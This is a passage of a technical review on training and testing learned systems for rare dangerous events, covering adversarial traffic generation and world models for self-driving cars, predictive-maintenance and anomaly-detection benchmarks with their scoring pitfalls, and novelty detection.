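Adversarial training concentrates on the dangerous cases. A program controls the surrounding vehicles and tries to make the driving model fail, the driving model trains on the result, and the two take turns. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a method of this kind called ADV-0. Let Y be a possible path for another vehicle, P(Y) its probability in ordinary traffic, and J(Y) the score the driving model can expect if the vehicle takes that path. The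 ideal attacker chooses Y with a probability proportional to:

P(Y) × e^(−J(Y)/τ)

The attacker thus favours paths that are both plausible and harmful, and the temperature τ sets the balance between the two. If two paths are equally common but one lowers the score by one point more, the attacker chooses the more harmful path only 1.2 times as often as the other at τ = 5, which is close to domain randomisation. At τ = 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often. In the experiments, 0.1 worked better than both 5 and values close to zero. The values close to zero probably did worse because constant worst-case attacks were too hard for the driving model early in training.

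Calculating this distribution exactly is infeasible, so ADV-0 approximates it with a neural network that generates paths. A quick geometric calculation estimates which of two generated paths would lower the driving model's performance more, and training makes the network more likely to generate that path. The estimates use the driving model's recent behaviour, so the attacks change as the model improves.

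The experiments compared ADV-0 with training on recorded traffic alone and with other forms of attack. All driving took place in the MetaDrive simulator, in scenes reconstructed from recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a crash, averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five training runs each. The last column averages the crash rates across recorded traffic and four kinds of adversarial traffic.

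| Traffic used in training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes in all test traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 32.0% |
| Simple attack rules | 20.1% | 28.7% |
| CAT, an earlier adversarial method | 18.3% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 with a fixed path generator | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0 in full | 15.9% | 24.0% |

ADV-0 reduced crashes by about a quarter without making ordinary driving worse. In recorded traffic, the cars completed 74 percent of their routes instead of 69 percent. Another test used dangerous scenes that occurred naturally in the recordings, such as those in which two vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of colliding. When the surrounding traffic reacted to the car, near misses occurred in 63 percent of these scenes, down from 90 percent, compared with 83 percent for CAT. The driving in this test is still simulated, although the scenes are real.

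Even the best version crashed in 16 percent of ordinary recorded scenes, while the average US driver crashes about twice in a million miles. A model this weak makes many mistakes that are easy for an attacker to find and easy to correct with training. The experiment does not show that the same method would find and remove the few failures of a car that almost never crashes.

The paper also proves a lower limit on the model's score in real traffic. It is the score under attack minus:

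√2 × γ/(1 − γ) × V × √D

Here V is the highest possible score, and D measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from the model of ordinary traffic. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less. With a typical γ of 0.99, the factor in front of V is about 140, so the limit is informative only if D is around 0.0001 or smaller. D will normally be much larger than that for an attacker that makes dangerous manoeuvres much more common. The proof also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which is most doubtful for rare events.

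An attacker can also falsify what the car perceives. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) limits how often the attacker can do this, so the attacker learns to strike when an error is most dangerous. Because this produces few attack examples, the method stores them separately from ordinary driving and trains the car on a mixture of both. This keeps the car from learning too little from the rare attacks or becoming needlessly cautious. Under attack in simulated traffic, the car collided in 3.67 percent of runs, 46 percent less often than cars trained with earlier methods. Natural sensor faults are not timed to cause the most danger, so the benefit against them could be smaller.

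Some generators start from knowledge of how accidents happen. In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a knowledge base of crash types and trained a model to select a suitable type for each scene. The model picks one vehicle to cause the collision and up to two others to block the car's escape. This produced a collision in 92.6 percent of scenes when the tested car replayed its recorded path. But a replayed car cannot brake or swerve to avoid a collision. ADV-0's attacks hit 91 percent of replayed cars but only 41 percent of cars controlled by a trained model. Wang and colleagues present their generator as a testing tool, and a high collision rate does not show that training on the generated scenes would make a car safer.

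### Generated camera data

The attackers described so far move vehicles, but a pedestrian detector needs images. World models, which learn to predict or generate how a scene develops, can produce these images as realistic video. Engineers can specify where each road user should be, or turn a sunny recording into a snowy one.

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Nvidia, 2025) measured how many real driving clips can be replaced by generated ones. It trained models to predict a car's path and compared combinations of real and generated clips that reached the same accuracy. One combination had 60,000 real clips and no generated ones, another had 50,000 real and 25,000 generated, and a third had 39,000 real and 117,000 generated. The first 25,000 generated clips therefore replaced 10,000 real clips, while the next 92,000 replaced only another 11,000. Small sets of generated clips aimed at particular weaknesses,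 such as scenes with vulnerable road users, improved performance in those areas without making overall driving worse.

*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many earlier studies overstated the benefit of generated images. Those studies typically trained a detector on generated images and then on real ones, and compared it with a detector trained only on the real ones for half as long in total. When Zeng and colleagues trained the real-only detector for equally long, it scored 38.4 out of 100 on real test images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Detectors that also trained on images from two of the best earlier generators scored slightly lower, at 37.1 and 38.1.

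Zeng and colleagues then generated data in a different way, by inserting 3D models of vehicles and other objects into existing videos and using a world model to add realistic shadows and reflections. This produced 420 new samples, compared with 28,130 real ones. For comparison, they also inserted the same objects without using the world model. The table shows the detection scores on real, higher-resolution images.

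| Training time | Real images only | With pasted objects | With objects rendered by the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

The gain is 4.6 points at the standard training time but 1.4 points at triple that time, so longer training alone could provide much of the initial benefit. The remaining gain is still notable for such a small addition. Most of the improvement was for buses, lorries and construction vehicles.

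The score averages over ordinary test images, so it is a poor measure of how well a detector handles dangerous events. It can even hide improvement on them. Inserting objects to the left of the car improved the score more than inserting them to the right, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is because most vehicles in the dataset appear on the left. A detector that got better at spotting vehicles in unusual places would score only slightly higher on such a test.

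### The sim-to-real gap just before a crash

One cause of the sim-to-real gap is that recorded traffic does not react to the simulated car. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), Wang Liang, chief R&D architect of Baidu's self-driving business, gives the example of new software that changes lanes a second earlier than the old version. The replayed vehicles still follow their recorded paths, which makes the test meaningless. Baidu promotes its own world model as the solution, since a world model can predict how other drivers would respond.

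However, a world model has to learn those responses from data, and recorded dangerous situations almost always end well because the driver braked in time. A model trained on such recordings can learn that a van crossing the car's path at short range is followed by a safe outcome. Its predictions could then be good on average but wrong in the dangerous situations that engineers want to simulate.

In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested whether two existing world models, Vista and GEM, could reproduce real accidents. For each of 100 dashcam videos, the models received a single frame from shortly before the collision and the path the car actually took, and had to generate the rest of the video. When the frame came from half a second before impact, when little could still prevent the crash, Vista generated a collision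 in 9 percent of cases and GEM in 12 percent. The generated car often slowed down or stopped, contrary to the given path. In other videos, the gap between the vehicles never closed, or the other vehicle vanished.

The researchers then trained their own model on a roughly equal mixture of ordinary driving and clips from accident videos, including 6,194 clips of crashes. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. This model generated the collision in 86 percent of cases. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the crash clips, because the training method changed too and the test videos came from the same collection as the accident footage. The model rarely added crashes to ordinary driving, however. It did so in 8 percent of 50 uneventful clips from that collection, compared with 2 percent for Vista and GEM, and in at most 1 percent of clips from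 nuScenes.

Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate is high when crashes are rare. Suppose one moment in 10,000 comes just before a crash, which is far more than in real traffic. If a system detects 86 percent of those moments and raises false alarms in 1 percent of the others, fewer than one in 100 of its predicted collisions would be real. A car that braked for every predicted collision would be unpleasant to ride in and might cause accidents.

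The researchers also used the world models to choose between two possible paths for a car. In 200 difficult NAVSIM scenes where only one path succeeded, choosing with the new model scored 0.78, compared with 0.64 for Vista and 0.96 for always choosing the correct path. Another test used images from a van that a person drove slowly towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model favoured braking at all 30 decision points, and Vista at nine. At the other 30, before the crossing, Vista always correctly favoured continuing, while the new model favoured braking too early at three. This is rare evidence from real sensors in a dangerous situation, but the 60 decision points come from only six drives, and neither model controlled the van.

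A world model's errors do more harm when a planner uses the model to choose the path with the best predicted outcome. If the model misses 88 percent of collisions, as GEM did, and the planner considers five dangerous paths, at least one of them will almost certainly look safe, assuming independent errors. If that path is also the quickest, the planner will choose it. According to *SAFER* (2026), a planner can improve on recorded driving only by considering manoeuvres that the data do not cover, but the world model is unreliable there, and the experience that would correct it consists of failures.

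SAFER gets these failures from a simulator. Trained driving programs and scripted disturbances cause mishaps, the simulation continues until the consequences are clear, and an expert labels each moment with the right action. In the CARLA simulator, the resulting system completed more of its routes than the methods it was compared with, including in towns absent from its training data. Another round of training on the situations with the least data made it safer. All of these tests were simulated, so they do not show whether the crashes it learned from resemble real ones. Dashcam videos record real crashes, but the Wisconsin researchers had to estimate the car's path from the images because the videos came without measurements of it.

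### Reasoning models and broader experience

Generated failures are of limited use in situations that nobody thought to generate. A person who has never seen an aeroplane on a motorway will still stop for one. As Liu and Feng point out, people learn to drive in less than 100 hours, which suggests that a good learner does not need thousands of examples of every hazard.

The usual reply is that learner drivers bring many years of other experience. A 17-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours and has learned how objects fall, how children behave and what it means when someone waves their arms. Newly qualified drivers also crash more often than experienced ones, so even a person is not a very safe driver after 100 hours of practice. A model might still acquire some of this general knowledge from text, images and video that have nothing to do with driving.

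Nvidia's Alpamayo models follow this approach. They build on a vision-language model, which has learned from large amounts of images and text, and produce a written explanation along with a planned path. Nvidia argues that a car must reason about cause and effect, as well as detect objects and predict their motion, to handle rare events. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced an early version. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, that version's training rewarded explanations that matched reference explanations, actions that agreed with the explanations, and smooth driving without collisions.

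The same article compares the reasoning model with a version trained on the same data except for the reasoning examples. In 75 simulated scenarios, the reasoning model had close encounters with other vehicles 11 percent of the time, against 17 percent for the other version. If each scenario ran once, that is about 8 encounters against 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is more informative than a ranking of unrelated models because it isolates the effect of the reasoning data, but it needs many more scenarios.

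A much smaller model has since scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-based driving model with 68 million parameters, trained in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public recordings. Both Alpamayo models have about 10 billion parameters, and Nvidia trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving. The small model's training data included about seven hours of scenes prepared for AlpaSim, which may have helped. An average score over simulated scenes also may not reflect how a model handles the rarest ones, where general knowledge should matter most. The result still shows that size and broad training do not guarantee better driving.

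KE:SAI attributes much of its success to preventing the network from learning shortcuts. Because most recorded driving is uneventful, a car's current speed predicts its speed a moment later very well. A network can therefore achieve a low training loss by maintaining its speed, and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI first trains the network to interpret camera images without knowing the speed, and provides the speed only in a later stage. This addresses one way ordinary data can teach dangerous behaviour, without requiring recordings of crashes.

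NVIDIA has released a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes a 32-billion-parameter model that receives images from all around the car and was further trained with reinforcement learning. KE:SAI's comparison does not include it. Large models also have to run fast enough on a car's own computer. A slow model might take a second to generate its explanation, and a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres in that time. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses this problem.

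### Mobileye's Meteor and Genario

Mobileye combines several of these ideas in two in-house tools. Meteor searches the company's recordings for situations where its software fails repeatedly, and Genario generates more examples of those situations. The public information about both tools comes from Mobileye.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, explain the reasoning. Since rare scenes barely affect the average loss, a detector can score well and still miss a fallen motorcyclist every time. They therefore propose to minimise the loss in whichever scenario is currently the worst:

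minimise over θ: the maximum over s of L(θ, s)

θ stands for the model's parameters, s for a scenario such as "motorcyclist lying in the road", and L(θ, s) for the average loss over many variations of that scenario. The fallen motorcyclist scenario now gets full weight in training, however rare it is. Averaging over variations also protects against labelling mistakes, because the single example with the highest loss might well be a correct detection with a wrong label.

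A vision-language model describes each clip in a collection of millions of hours of video in about 120 words, and rates properties such as visibility and rarity. When the driving software fails on a clip, Meteor proposes a cause. In one example, the detector seemed to give too little weight to people whose head or legs were hidden, so Meteor searched for similar cases with queries such as "torso visible, no legs". If the software does clearly worse than usual on these clips, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds clips of this kind to the training data. When there are too few such clips, Genario generates artificial scenes with different lighting, weather, road layouts and obstacle positions.

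This procedure suits failures that Mobileye's fleet has recorded but that ordinary training neglects. It starts from failures on existing training data, so a hazard absent from that data cannot trigger it. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) states that Meteor does not target "black swan" events, which are combinations of conditions so unusual that they will hardly ever recur. Genario's scenes could help with variations on a known hazard, but only if its generative model is accurate in dangerous situations, in which Vista and GEM were inaccurate.

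Neither article reports how much the tools reduced any error rate, or whether focusing on the worst scenarios made ordinary driving worse. Mobileye could measure both by keeping real examples of each failure out of Meteor's training data, then testing the software on those examples and on a sample of everyday driving before and after using the tools.

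## Benchmark studies of machine and plant monitoring

Learned components also monitor engines, pumps and water plants. A fault detector checks whether something is wrong now, and a life predictor estimates how many more hours or flights a part will last. Neither controls the equipment, so their mistakes cause harm only by affecting what people do. A missed fault may lead to an accident, and a false alarm may lead to a needless inspection. Researchers compare these components on a few public datasets, where most failures are simulated or staged.

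### Run-to-failure and censored records

The ideal training example for a model that predicts how long a machine will last is a run-to-failure record, which follows a machine from healthy operation until it breaks. Maintenance crews produce such records when they wait for a breakdown before making repairs. In *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods*, Jamshidi, Kim and Arif (2025) consider this approach suitable mainly for non-critical equipment. Preventive maintenance, done on a fixed schedule, and predictive maintenance, guided by sensor data, leave mostly censored records, which end before the machine fails.

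Suppose a plant installs ten identical pumps and replaces any that still work after 1,000 hours. Four fail earlier, after 300, 500, 700 and 900 hours. The estimated average life depends heavily on how an analyst treats the other six:

| Treatment of the six replaced pumps | Estimated average life |
|---|---|
| Left out | 600 hours |
| Counted as failing at 1,000 hours | 840 hours |
| Counted as lasting longer than 1,000 hours | 2,100 hours |

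Karazian and colleagues warn that two shortcuts bias the estimate. Leaving out the six pumps keeps only those that failed early, and counting the six as failures ignores that they would have kept running.

The third estimate comes from survival analysis, a branch of statistics that uses incomplete lifetimes. Assume that the pumps fail at a constant rate λ per hour. A pump that fails after t hours contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for a given λ. A pump that is still working after t hours contributes only its chance of lasting that long, e^(−λt). The ten pumps ran for 8,400 hours in total, so multiplying their contributions gives:

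λ⁴ × e^(−8,400λ)

This is highest when λ = 4/8,400, or one failure in 2,100 hours.

The estimate assumes a constant failure rate. No pump ran for longer than 1,000 hours, so the data cannot show whether pumps start to wear out at, say, 1,200 hours. The calculation also assumes that crews remove pumps regardless of their condition. A fixed schedule satisfies this assumption, but predictive maintenance violates it, because crews then remove the pumps that vibrate most. Survival analysis treats these pumps as if they had an average remaining life, so it overestimates pump life. This error grows as crews get better at spotting failing pumps.

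Karazian and colleagues combine survival analysis with a neural network. The network takes a machine's recent sensor data and estimates its hazard in each future time interval, the probability that it fails in that interval if it has survived until then. With hazards of 10, 20 and 50 percent, the chance of surviving three intervals is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 percent. A recorded failure trains the network to predict a high hazard in the interval of the failure and low hazards before it. A censored record, from a machine removed before it failed, trains the network only to predict survival up to removal.

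Censored records, which end before the part fails, are less informative than complete ones, and the loss depends on how the part wears. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, calculate the loss for several wear patterns. In their model of a bearing, damage grows with the cube of the elapsed share of its life, so a bearing halfway through its life has only an eighth of its final damage. If every record stops at that point, engineers need at least 32 times as many records as they would with complete ones to estimate the bearing's condition equally well. Another of their formulas gives a factor of 128 for predicting the time of failure. For parts that deteriorate fastest when new, records covering 60 percent of the life keep 96 percent of the information. Preventive maintenance therefore removes the most useful data for parts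 that wear out late and suddenly, which are also the parts where a warning is most valuable.

### Simulated engines and staged attacks

C-MAPSS, the most familiar dataset for life prediction, comes from a NASA simulation of a commercial aircraft engine. *Predictive Maintenance* (Ürgen and Altınel, 2026) describes two of its four parts. The simplest, FD001, has 100 training engines and 100 test engines, all flying at sea level with gradual wear in the high-pressure compressor. FD004 has 249 training engines and 248 test engines, with six flight regimes and wear in the fan as well as the compressor. Both provide readings from 21 simulated sensors for each flight.

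Its successor, N-CMAPSS, has more realistic flight conditions, but its failures are still simulated. According to *CruiseBench* (2026), it models wear under flight profiles recorded on real aircraft, and the wear depends on how each engine has operated.

These engines differ from a real fleet in ways that make prediction easier. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) notes that every engine in its benchmark runs to catastrophic failure, whereas records from operational fleets are largely censored. Every engine also has at least one deteriorating component, and its condition never improves, so the data contain no overhauled engines from which a life predictor could learn.

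The Tennessee Eastman process is the usual simulated test for chemical plants. Engineers at the Eastman company published it in 1993 with 20 preset disturbances, such as a change in feed composition or a sticking valve. Researchers can generate as many examples of these disturbances as they need. However, a detector that recognises all 20 may still miss a fault that the simulation does not include.

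SWaT is a scaled-down physical water-treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research. Its best-known dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) counts 36 attacks, while *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues) counts 41 anomalies. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) counts 35 separate stretches of data labelled as attacks in SWaT, one of them ten hours long, and 14 in WADI, a related water-distribution testbed.

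SWaT contains measurements from real sensors in a physical water treatment testbed, but researchers chose the attacks and their timing. An attacker who forces a valve open causes a sudden change, while a corroding valve may deteriorate over months. The eleven-day recording is too short to capture such gradual faults or the differences between summer and winter operation.

Some datasets contain real failures. Le and Nguyen use one with 124 battery cells charged and discharged until they wore out, and another with training records from six bearings run to failure on a test rig. Batteries and bearings are cheap enough to destroy, unlike aircraft engines. Kim and colleagues use NASA spacecraft data with anomalies taken from incident reports, and Karazian and colleagues include field data on a component of Scania vehicles.

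Models that predict remaining life do well on the simulated engines. Ürgen and Altınel's network has a typical error of 13.28 flights on FD001 and 15.71 on FD004. They present it as a predictor for combat aircraft, but they trained it on data from a simulated commercial engine and imitate combat by applying stress factors to that data.

Comparing such errors between papers is difficult. Many researchers cap the remaining life at 125 flights, since an engine with more life left than that shows little wear. If an engine has 250 flights left and the model predicts 125, the error is 125 flights without the cap and zero with it. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator* (2025) notes that C-MAPSS studies often follow different protocols, and *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* acknowledges that its cap gives it an advantage over studies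 without one. For N-CMAPSS, *CruiseBench* recommends that researchers also state which stage of the flight they use and how they thin out the readings.

### Learning only normal behaviour

The most common way to manage without failure data is to train a detector on normal operation. The detector may predict the next sensor readings from recent ones, or compress a stretch of readings into a few numbers and try to reconstruct it. Because it has learned only normal patterns, it should make larger errors when the plant behaves differently. It raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a detector trained on normal SWaT data, sets its threshold so that 99 percent of the normal validation examples fall below it.

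Researchers usually report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged readings that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous readings that are flagged). It is high only if both are. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, used 250 recordings to test six standard detectors that work without labelled failures. Each recording contained one anomaly, typically 0.34 percent of the readings. The best detector for each recording had a median F1 of 0.61, against 0.02 for random guessing. The detectors clearly find some anomalies, but Lyu chose the best detector and threshold for each recording after the fact, whereas a plant operator has to choose both before the fault occurs.

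Kim and colleagues found that untrained networks with random parameters scored about as well as published detectors on some benchmarks. These networks output values close to zero for any input, so their reconstruction error is roughly the size of the sensor readings. Kim and colleagues explain that the most common type of anomaly in these datasets is a sudden jump in a sensor value, which makes the readings larger. A simple limit on each sensor might catch many of the same anomalies. Faults are harder to detect when every reading stays within its usual range but the readings are no longer consistent with each other, as when a pump draws normal power while the flow slowly falls.

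The method also depends on the training data being normal. Kim and colleagues note that the spacecraft training data contain unlabelled anomalies, which a detector may learn to accept. The opposite problem is healthy operation missing from the training data, such as a plant's first cold start of the winter, which the detector may mistake for a fault. (Camera systems face a similar problem with unfamiliar scenes.)

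### Transfer between machines and operating conditions

If one group of machines has many recorded failures and another has none, engineers can try to transfer what a model learned on the first group to the second. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Wang, Ragab and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for doing this with aircraft engines. In one common method, a network called an encoder converts sensor readings into a smaller set of features, and a second network predicts from those features which group an engine belongs to. Training adjusts the encoder so that the second network fails but the features can still be used to predict the remaining life of the engines with known failures. If training succeeds, the features no longer reveal the group, and a life predictor that works for one group may also work for the other.

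Maintenance can make this matching misleading. Suppose the first group consists of simulated engines run to failure and the second of airline engines that crews always repair early, so that hardly any are badly worn. If training forces the features of the two groups to look alike overall, the encoder may make some healthy airline engines resemble worn simulated ones. Wang and colleagues describe a method that reduces this risk by giving little weight to pairs of engines whose remaining lives differ greatly. But the remaining lives of the airline engines are unknown, so the method estimates them with a model trained on the simulated engines, whose accuracy on airline engines is itself in doubt. Other methods match takeoff with takeoff and cruise with cruise, which is safer because the flight phase is known.

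In *Pretrain, Prompt, and Transfer*, Xu, Ali and colleagues (2024) used transfer learning to adapt models to new versions of a lift's control software and to new driving conditions for self-driving vehicles. Transfer lowered the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less heavily than squared error does, by at least 21.32 points. However, the models predicted passengers' waiting times and the time to a collision, not mechanical breakdowns. Engineers can soon check a model adapted to a new lift, because the lift produces waiting times from its first day, whereas a new type of engine may fly for years before it produces a failure to check against.

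Transfer can also make a model worse, which Holst and Lohweg call negative transfer. Their example is image networks that have learned to recognise objects mainly by texture. Such networks are poorly suited to sorting screws and nuts, which differ mainly in shape. Without failure data from the new machine, engineers may not notice the harm.

### Building physical laws into the model

A model that starts with what engineers know about how machines wear has less to learn from data. The model in *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations* (Zhuang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) builds in the principle that damage does not heal by itself. It keeps an internal health value for each engine and adds a constant downward push to it. Training also penalises any rise in this value. When sensor data are missing, the downward push keeps the health estimate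 from drifting back up.

Zhuang and colleagues removed readings from C-MAPSS at random and in blocks to imitate faulty sensors. With 90 percent of the FD004 readings missing, their model's typical error was 22.18 flights, compared with 24.84 for the next best method. On N-CMAPSS, its average error over nine kinds of disturbance was 11.44, compared with 15.32. Frequent gaps still raised the model's error on N-CMAPSS from 7.37 to 19.07.

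The downward push encourages steady deterioration but does not guarantee it, although Zhuang and colleagues write that it does. Their equation also contains random noise and terms learned by the network, which can outweigh the push. The lack of a guarantee may be an advantage in practice, since workshops repair engines and cleaning a compressor restores some of its performance. Wear never reverses in the simulated data, so the data suit a model that assumes irreversible wear. The experiments cannot show how that assumption would perform on a fleet with repairs.

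Le and Nguyen estimate how much physical knowledge could reduce the need for data. For a typical recurrent network on FD001, they calculate that knowing the correct form of the wear curve reduces the number of run-to-failure records needed by 93 percent, and for a larger transformer network by 99 percent. A simple linear model gains nothing because it has so few parameters. These figures are theoretical, and Le and Nguyen's comparison of the theory with published results is rough. By their formula, a model needs data from about 200 engines to reach a typical error of 20 flights on FD001, while published models reach 12 to 14 flights with 100 engines.

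Assuming the wrong physical law causes an error that more data cannot remove. If a bearing's damage follows a cubic curve and engineers assume a straight line, the typical gap between the two curves is about 28 percent of the final damage. If they assume an exponential curve, the gap is about 3 percent. Le and Nguyen convert these gaps directly into errors in remaining life. This is only an approximation, because remaining life falls by one hour every hour whatever the shape of the wear curve. Still, they calculate that with only six bearings, even the straight line would do better than a flexible network without physics, because the network would have far too little data to learn the curve.

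Physical knowledge helps most with failures that engineers understand, such as fatigue cracks and worn bearings. A model of compressor wear provides no warning of a maintenance error or a foreign object in the engine.

### Scoring rules that favour random detectors

For years, many detectors had F1 scores above 0.9 on SWaT and similar benchmarks. Much of this success came from a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts every reading in an anomaly as correctly flagged if the detector flags at least one of them. The rationale is that one alarm is enough for an operator to respond.

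The rule can count one lucky hit as thousands of correctly flagged readings, while a false alarm counts as only one error. Suppose 5 percent of the readings are anomalous, each anomaly lasts 1,000 readings, and a detector flags one reading in 200 at random. The chance that it misses a whole anomaly is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, so its adjusted recall is 99.3 percent. In a million readings, it gets about 49,700 correct flags under the rule and 4,750 false ones, a precision of 91 percent. Its F1 score is 0.95, compared with 0.009 without the adjustment.

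Kim and colleagues proved that random scores can come close to a perfect F1 under this rule when anomalies are long, and in their experiments, random scores beat most published detectors. Lyu obtained an F1 of 0.891 with random scores on artificial data. The rule also inflates the scores of real detectors. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 with the same alarms.

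Point adjustment inflates scores especially on SWaT because one of the attacks lasts ten hours. At one reading per second, this attack accounts for about 36,000 of the roughly 55,000 anomalous readings in the test data. Flagging a single reading during the attack, even in its last minute, therefore gives an adjusted recall of almost two-thirds. Among the published SWaT results that Kim and colleagues compared, adjusted and unadjusted F1 scores had a correlation of −0.59, so a high adjusted score did not indicate a good detector.

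Kim and colleagues proposed applying the adjustment only when a detector flags more than a chosen share of an anomaly, and other researchers have developed further measures. Lyu tested whether random detectors can score well under these measures, counting a success when a random detector reached 90 percent of the best real detector's score. With a single attempt, random detectors succeeded on at most 11 percent of the 250 recordings. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, the success rate rose to 98 percent under a measure called affiliation F1, but only from 2 to 8 percent under another, VUS-PR. Many researchers train a network several times from different random starting points, and reporting only the best run inflates the score in the same way.

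VUS-PR gives partial credit for alarms shortly before or after an anomaly, but a wide margin also rewards chance hits. In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that widening the margin from zero to 128 readings raised the average score of a random detector from 0.03 to 0.16. Their version, which adjusts the margin to each anomaly and corrects for chance, scores the same detector 0.04. Lyu's tests did not include SWaT or WADI, so it is still unknown how the replacement measures behave on those datasets.

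### False alarms when faults are rare

Even a fairly measured benchmark score can be a poor guide to a detector's performance in a working plant, because faults are much rarer there. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of faults (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99 percent of healthy cases (its specificity), and one case in 10,000 is a fault. In a million cases, it raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The world model's predicted collisions have a similar problem.

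The *PhaseNet++* test set contains 546 attack examples and 2,080 normal ones. On these examples, the same detector would raise about 541 true alarms and 21 false ones, so 96 percent of its alarms would be true. This share is higher than in the plant because faults are about 2,000 times as common in the test set, not because the detector is better. Benchmarks need many faults to measure sensitivity. Engineers can reuse the measured sensitivity and specificity if the benchmark's faults and healthy operation resemble the plant's, but they have to recalculate the precision with the plant's own fault rate.

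If one case in 10,000 is a fault, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real. Measuring a rate that low requires a long record of healthy operation, which most plants have and which is much easier to obtain than a record of failures. Engineers can then raise the alarm threshold until the number of false alarms is tolerable, but without examples of real faults they cannot tell how many the higher threshold would miss.

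Requiring several alarms in a row also helps, but false alarms tend to cluster, as a car's missed detections do in consecutive camera frames. An unusual but healthy state, such as a slow start-up, may trigger the detector for as long as it lasts. A second check of a different kind, such as an inspection or another type of sensor, is less likely to repeat the mistake.

How many false alarms a plant can accept depends on how much disruption each one causes. A hundred false alarms for every real fault may be acceptable if a technician can dismiss each one by looking at a chart for a minute, but not if each one shuts down a turbine. Studies that compare a detector's benchmark score with its later record in a working plant are hard to find. Such a study would need to count the false alarms and the faults that the detector missed, and measure how far in advance it warned of the others. It would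 also have to deal with censoring, because crews often replace a part after an alarm, which leaves no record of whether or when it would have failed.

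## Tests of whether a model notices unfamiliar situations

Engineers who cannot collect examples of every failure in advance can try to make a system detect unfamiliar situations and switch to safer behaviour. For example, a car might slow down when its camera picks up an object unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call detecting such situations novelty detection, and the National Academies recommend a separate novelty detector for every learned component.

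### Four signs of an unfamiliar input

Most detectors calculate a novelty score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any category. If confidence is low, the input may be new. But the probabilities always add up to 1, so they can't indicate that an object belongs to none of the categories. Confidence may also be low for a familiar image that shows two objects.

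Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested confidence scores on 14 image classifiers. When the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, it also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of novel images. Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, give the example of a wall-following robot whose classifier had seen only a small part of the possible sensor readings. The classifier was almost 100 percent accurate on the training data and 66 percent on the test data, but its confidence stayed very high on readings far from any training example.

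Other detectors use distance. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the training examples of each category form a cluster. If a new image has features z, and a cluster has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance between them is:

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix scales each direction by how much the training examples vary in it. A shift of one unit is ordinary in a direction where examples typically vary by two units, but extreme in one where they vary by a tenth of a unit. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest cluster.

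A third approach trains several networks from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. The networks should agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as training data accumulate, even on inputs that remain novel. In their demonstration, a statistical approximation of such a group of networks, trained on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, became worse at detecting novelty when given more training data.

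Reconstruction error, which plant-monitoring detectors use, can also reveal unfamiliar parts of an image. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues tested one such method, JSR-Net, on images of Indian streets. At the threshold that caught 95 percent of the pixels in unexpected objects, it wrongly flagged 8 percent of normal pixels on the road surface but 56 percent across the whole scene. Road surfaces look much alike, but a crowded street is probably hard to reconstruct even when everything in it is familiar.

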